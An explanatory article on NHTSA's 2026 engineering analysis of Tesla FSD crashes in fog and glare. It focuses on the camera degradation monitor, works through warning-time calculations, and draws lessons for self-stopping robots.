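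On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and it planned to analyze six more recent incidents. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's closing summary of the first stage, describes the alleged problem more specifically than before, as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver, so the investigation now focuses on the camera degradation monitor.

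### What NHTSA found

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. If a monitor never detects glare, it needs a better detector. A lower threshold or a shorter persistence rule may be enough if it detects glare too late. NHTSA doesn't break down the nine crashes by type of fault or give the warning times in seconds.

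Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. Again, the system either didn't detect the degraded camera input or gave the driver too little warning. In each of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Automatic braking can't respond to a vehicle that the software hasn't detected, so only the driver could prevent a collision. The monitor and the driving software both depend on the cameras, so the same glare can make both fail.

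Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would not necessarily have prevented them, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver still has time to act. When NHTSA opened its engineering analysis, its summary extended the agency's concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". At that time, the agency didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

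The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not consistently identify crashes with FSD engaged because of limits in its data and labeling, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA had already opened a separate audit, described in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), because many of Tesla's crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes.

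The nine crashes can't be used to calculate the warning's miss rate, because crash reports leave out every drive on which the warning came in time, and nobody has published how far these cars drove in fog or glare.

### Timing a warning at 30 m/s

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one of them, the agency asks which visibility conditions make FSD hand control to the driver. For each condition and severity, Tesla has to give four time intervals:

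- from the moment the obscurity comes into view until the system recognizes it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- from initial detection until the driver receives an alert
- from the alert until FSD disengages

Tesla also has to describe any braking or steering at or before disengagement, and to list the conditions that the system can't recognize at all.

The intervals before the decision and before the alert both start when the system detects the problem, so adding all four intervals would count some of the time twice. The driver's reaction time is additional, and NHTSA asks for data on it in another request.

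The letter contains no measured values, so the times in this example are assumptions. A car is traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), so it covers 30 m during each second of delay. As it comes over a hill, low sun suddenly washes out the camera images.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start of glare to recognition | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Recognition to alert | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Alert to the driver's braking | 2.0 s | 60 m |
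| Braking at 6 m/s² | 5.0 s | 75 m |
| Total | 8.5 s | 180 m |

Suppose a truck is standing 150 m ahead when the glare begins. If the monitor takes 1.5 s to recognize the glare and alert the driver, as in the table, the car hits the truck at about 19 m/s (68 km/h). To stop in time, the driver has to start braking within 2.5 s of the glare beginning. Since the driver takes 2 s to react, the monitor has to give the alert within 0.5 s.

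The time between alert and disengagement matters because FSD can keep controlling the car while the driver reacts. If FSD disengaged at the moment of the alert, the car would travel 60 m with nobody steering during the driver's two-second reaction time. If it stayed engaged and braked gently at 2 m/s², the car would cover 56 m in that time and slow to 26 m/s. The driver would then need 56 m to stop instead of 75 m, reducing the total distance from 180 m to 157 m.

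An alert 1 s before impact comes too late for this driver, who needs 2 s to react. Automatic braking that started 0.2 s after the alert would not help much either, because the car would still hit the truck at about 25 m/s.

A fog bank can give more time, because the interval starts when the fog comes into view. If the monitor recognizes fog 200 m ahead as quickly as it recognizes glare in the example, the driver can stop before reaching it. Braking from 30 m/s takes 75 m, so if the driver can see only 60 m inside the fog, even an instant alert there may be too late, and the car has to slow down before it enters. With the example's delay of 3.5 s, the car could stop within 60 m only if it were traveling at 13 m/s (47 km/h) or slower.

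NHTSA asks for the information needed to do this calculation with real values. It also asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

### Whether the driver notices the alert

NHTSA infers from the circumstances of the nine crashes that drivers may not have known that FSD's view was impaired or that they had to intervene. Many of its requests therefore concern what the driver saw and heard.

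Tesla has to list every alert about poor visibility with its color, text size, loudness, position and duration, as well as the confidence threshold that triggers it. NHTSA also asks whether drivers can swipe the alert away or turn it off, and which studies of human behavior influenced the design. For each crash, Tesla has to count the visibility alerts during that drive, separated into those with sound, those without sound, and those the driver never received. An alert that appeared only in the car's internal records would mean that the car detected poor visibility but didn't warn the driver.

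In one request, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether Tesla tested how this affected drivers' ability to respond. A driver who is looking away may not notice a silent yellow message for some time, and in the example the car travels another 30 m for each second of delay. A quieter alert can still be reasonable if the old one was causing alarm fatigue.

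For every public update since April 2023, NHTSA also requires Tesla to describe any changes intended to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, along with any resulting increase in missed detections. For two versions of the monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", the agency wants the thresholds, the counts of correct and incorrect detections, and the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust. It could use this information to check whether Tesla made the monitor less sensitive to avoid annoying drivers.

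Drivers' expectations also affect how closely they watch the road. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each one implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions".

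### Tesla's position

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must always be ready to intervene, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, a news report on a separate investigation of traffic violations. This reasonably describes the driver's duty, but it doesn't show whether the camera degradation monitor works. A driver watching the road can see fog but can't easily tell how badly it affects the cameras.

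Tesla says it has solved the problem of glare in its camera software. In April 2025, an analyst asked Musk how a camera-only system would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare doesn't blind the cameras because Tesla uses "direct photon count", according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Normally, an image processor converts the sensor's readings into a picture for people to look at. Musk said that this step washes out the image and adds noise, and that skipping it lets the car drive almost straight at the sun.

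The explanation is plausible for some kinds of glare. Suppose a sensor records 4,096 levels of brightness and the processor reduces them to 256. Two bright areas with readings of 3,900 and 4,000 could both become 255 in the picture, while the raw data would keep the difference. But if the sun drives both readings to 4,095, the difference is lost before the data reaches any software. Raw readings also can't restore light that fog or dust has blocked. For fog, Musk claimed only that the cars see about as well as people, or slightly better, and he didn't address dust.

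NHTSA has asked which cars and software versions use the feature, whether the feature would have helped in each crash, and whether Tesla changed the monitor's thresholds because of it. If the driving software works from raw readings, a monitor tuned on processed pictures could warn about glare that no longer affects the software, or miss a fault that does affect it.

Musk also defends removing radar. In messages to the news site Electrek, he wrote that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful information and that cameras alone are safer, but he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes these messages and reports on an internal Tesla document that NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of cameras. Electrek infers from the title, "Radar Saves Us", that Tesla knew cameras alone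 were less safe, but the title is weak evidence because the document isn't public.

### The investigation in December 2026

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those on the individual crashes, the list of alerts, photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". Tesla's answer on the four time intervals was still due on August 12.

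The investigation appears to have still been open in early December, with no recall and no finding of defect. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) described it as unresolved on December 5, but that article is AI-generated and adds little to the official record. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, after which NHTSA either closes the case or pushes for a recall. On that schedule, this one would end by about September 2027. Until then, NHTSA's findings are concerns based on the crashes it has reviewed, and Tesla may still be able to rebut them.

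### What applies to robots that can stop themselves

Any robot with a camera monitor can have the same detection problem, so the engineer should record camera faults independently of the monitor. Records of only the faults that triggered an alarm leave out every fault the monitor missed. NHTSA avoids this in its letter by also counting crashes where a later assessment or a customer's complaint points to poor visibility.

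A robot that can stop itself doesn't have to wait for a person to react. In the example, the driver's reaction accounts for 60 of the 180 m. A robot arm avoids that delay by stopping before it calls anyone, so the color and sound of the alert matter much less in the emergency itself.

Camera degradation warnings matter more for a robot that depends on a supervisor to intervene. In an earlier analysis of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. It found that crashes were often severe when the driver wasn't paying attention and the car met something it couldn't handle, because neither reacted properly. A remote operator watching several robots could fail in the same way.

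Tesla's thresholds wouldn't suit a robot arm either, because a false stop can kill someone on a highway but usually only delays work by a few minutes at a workbench. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so we don't know whether the cameras played any part in the stops.
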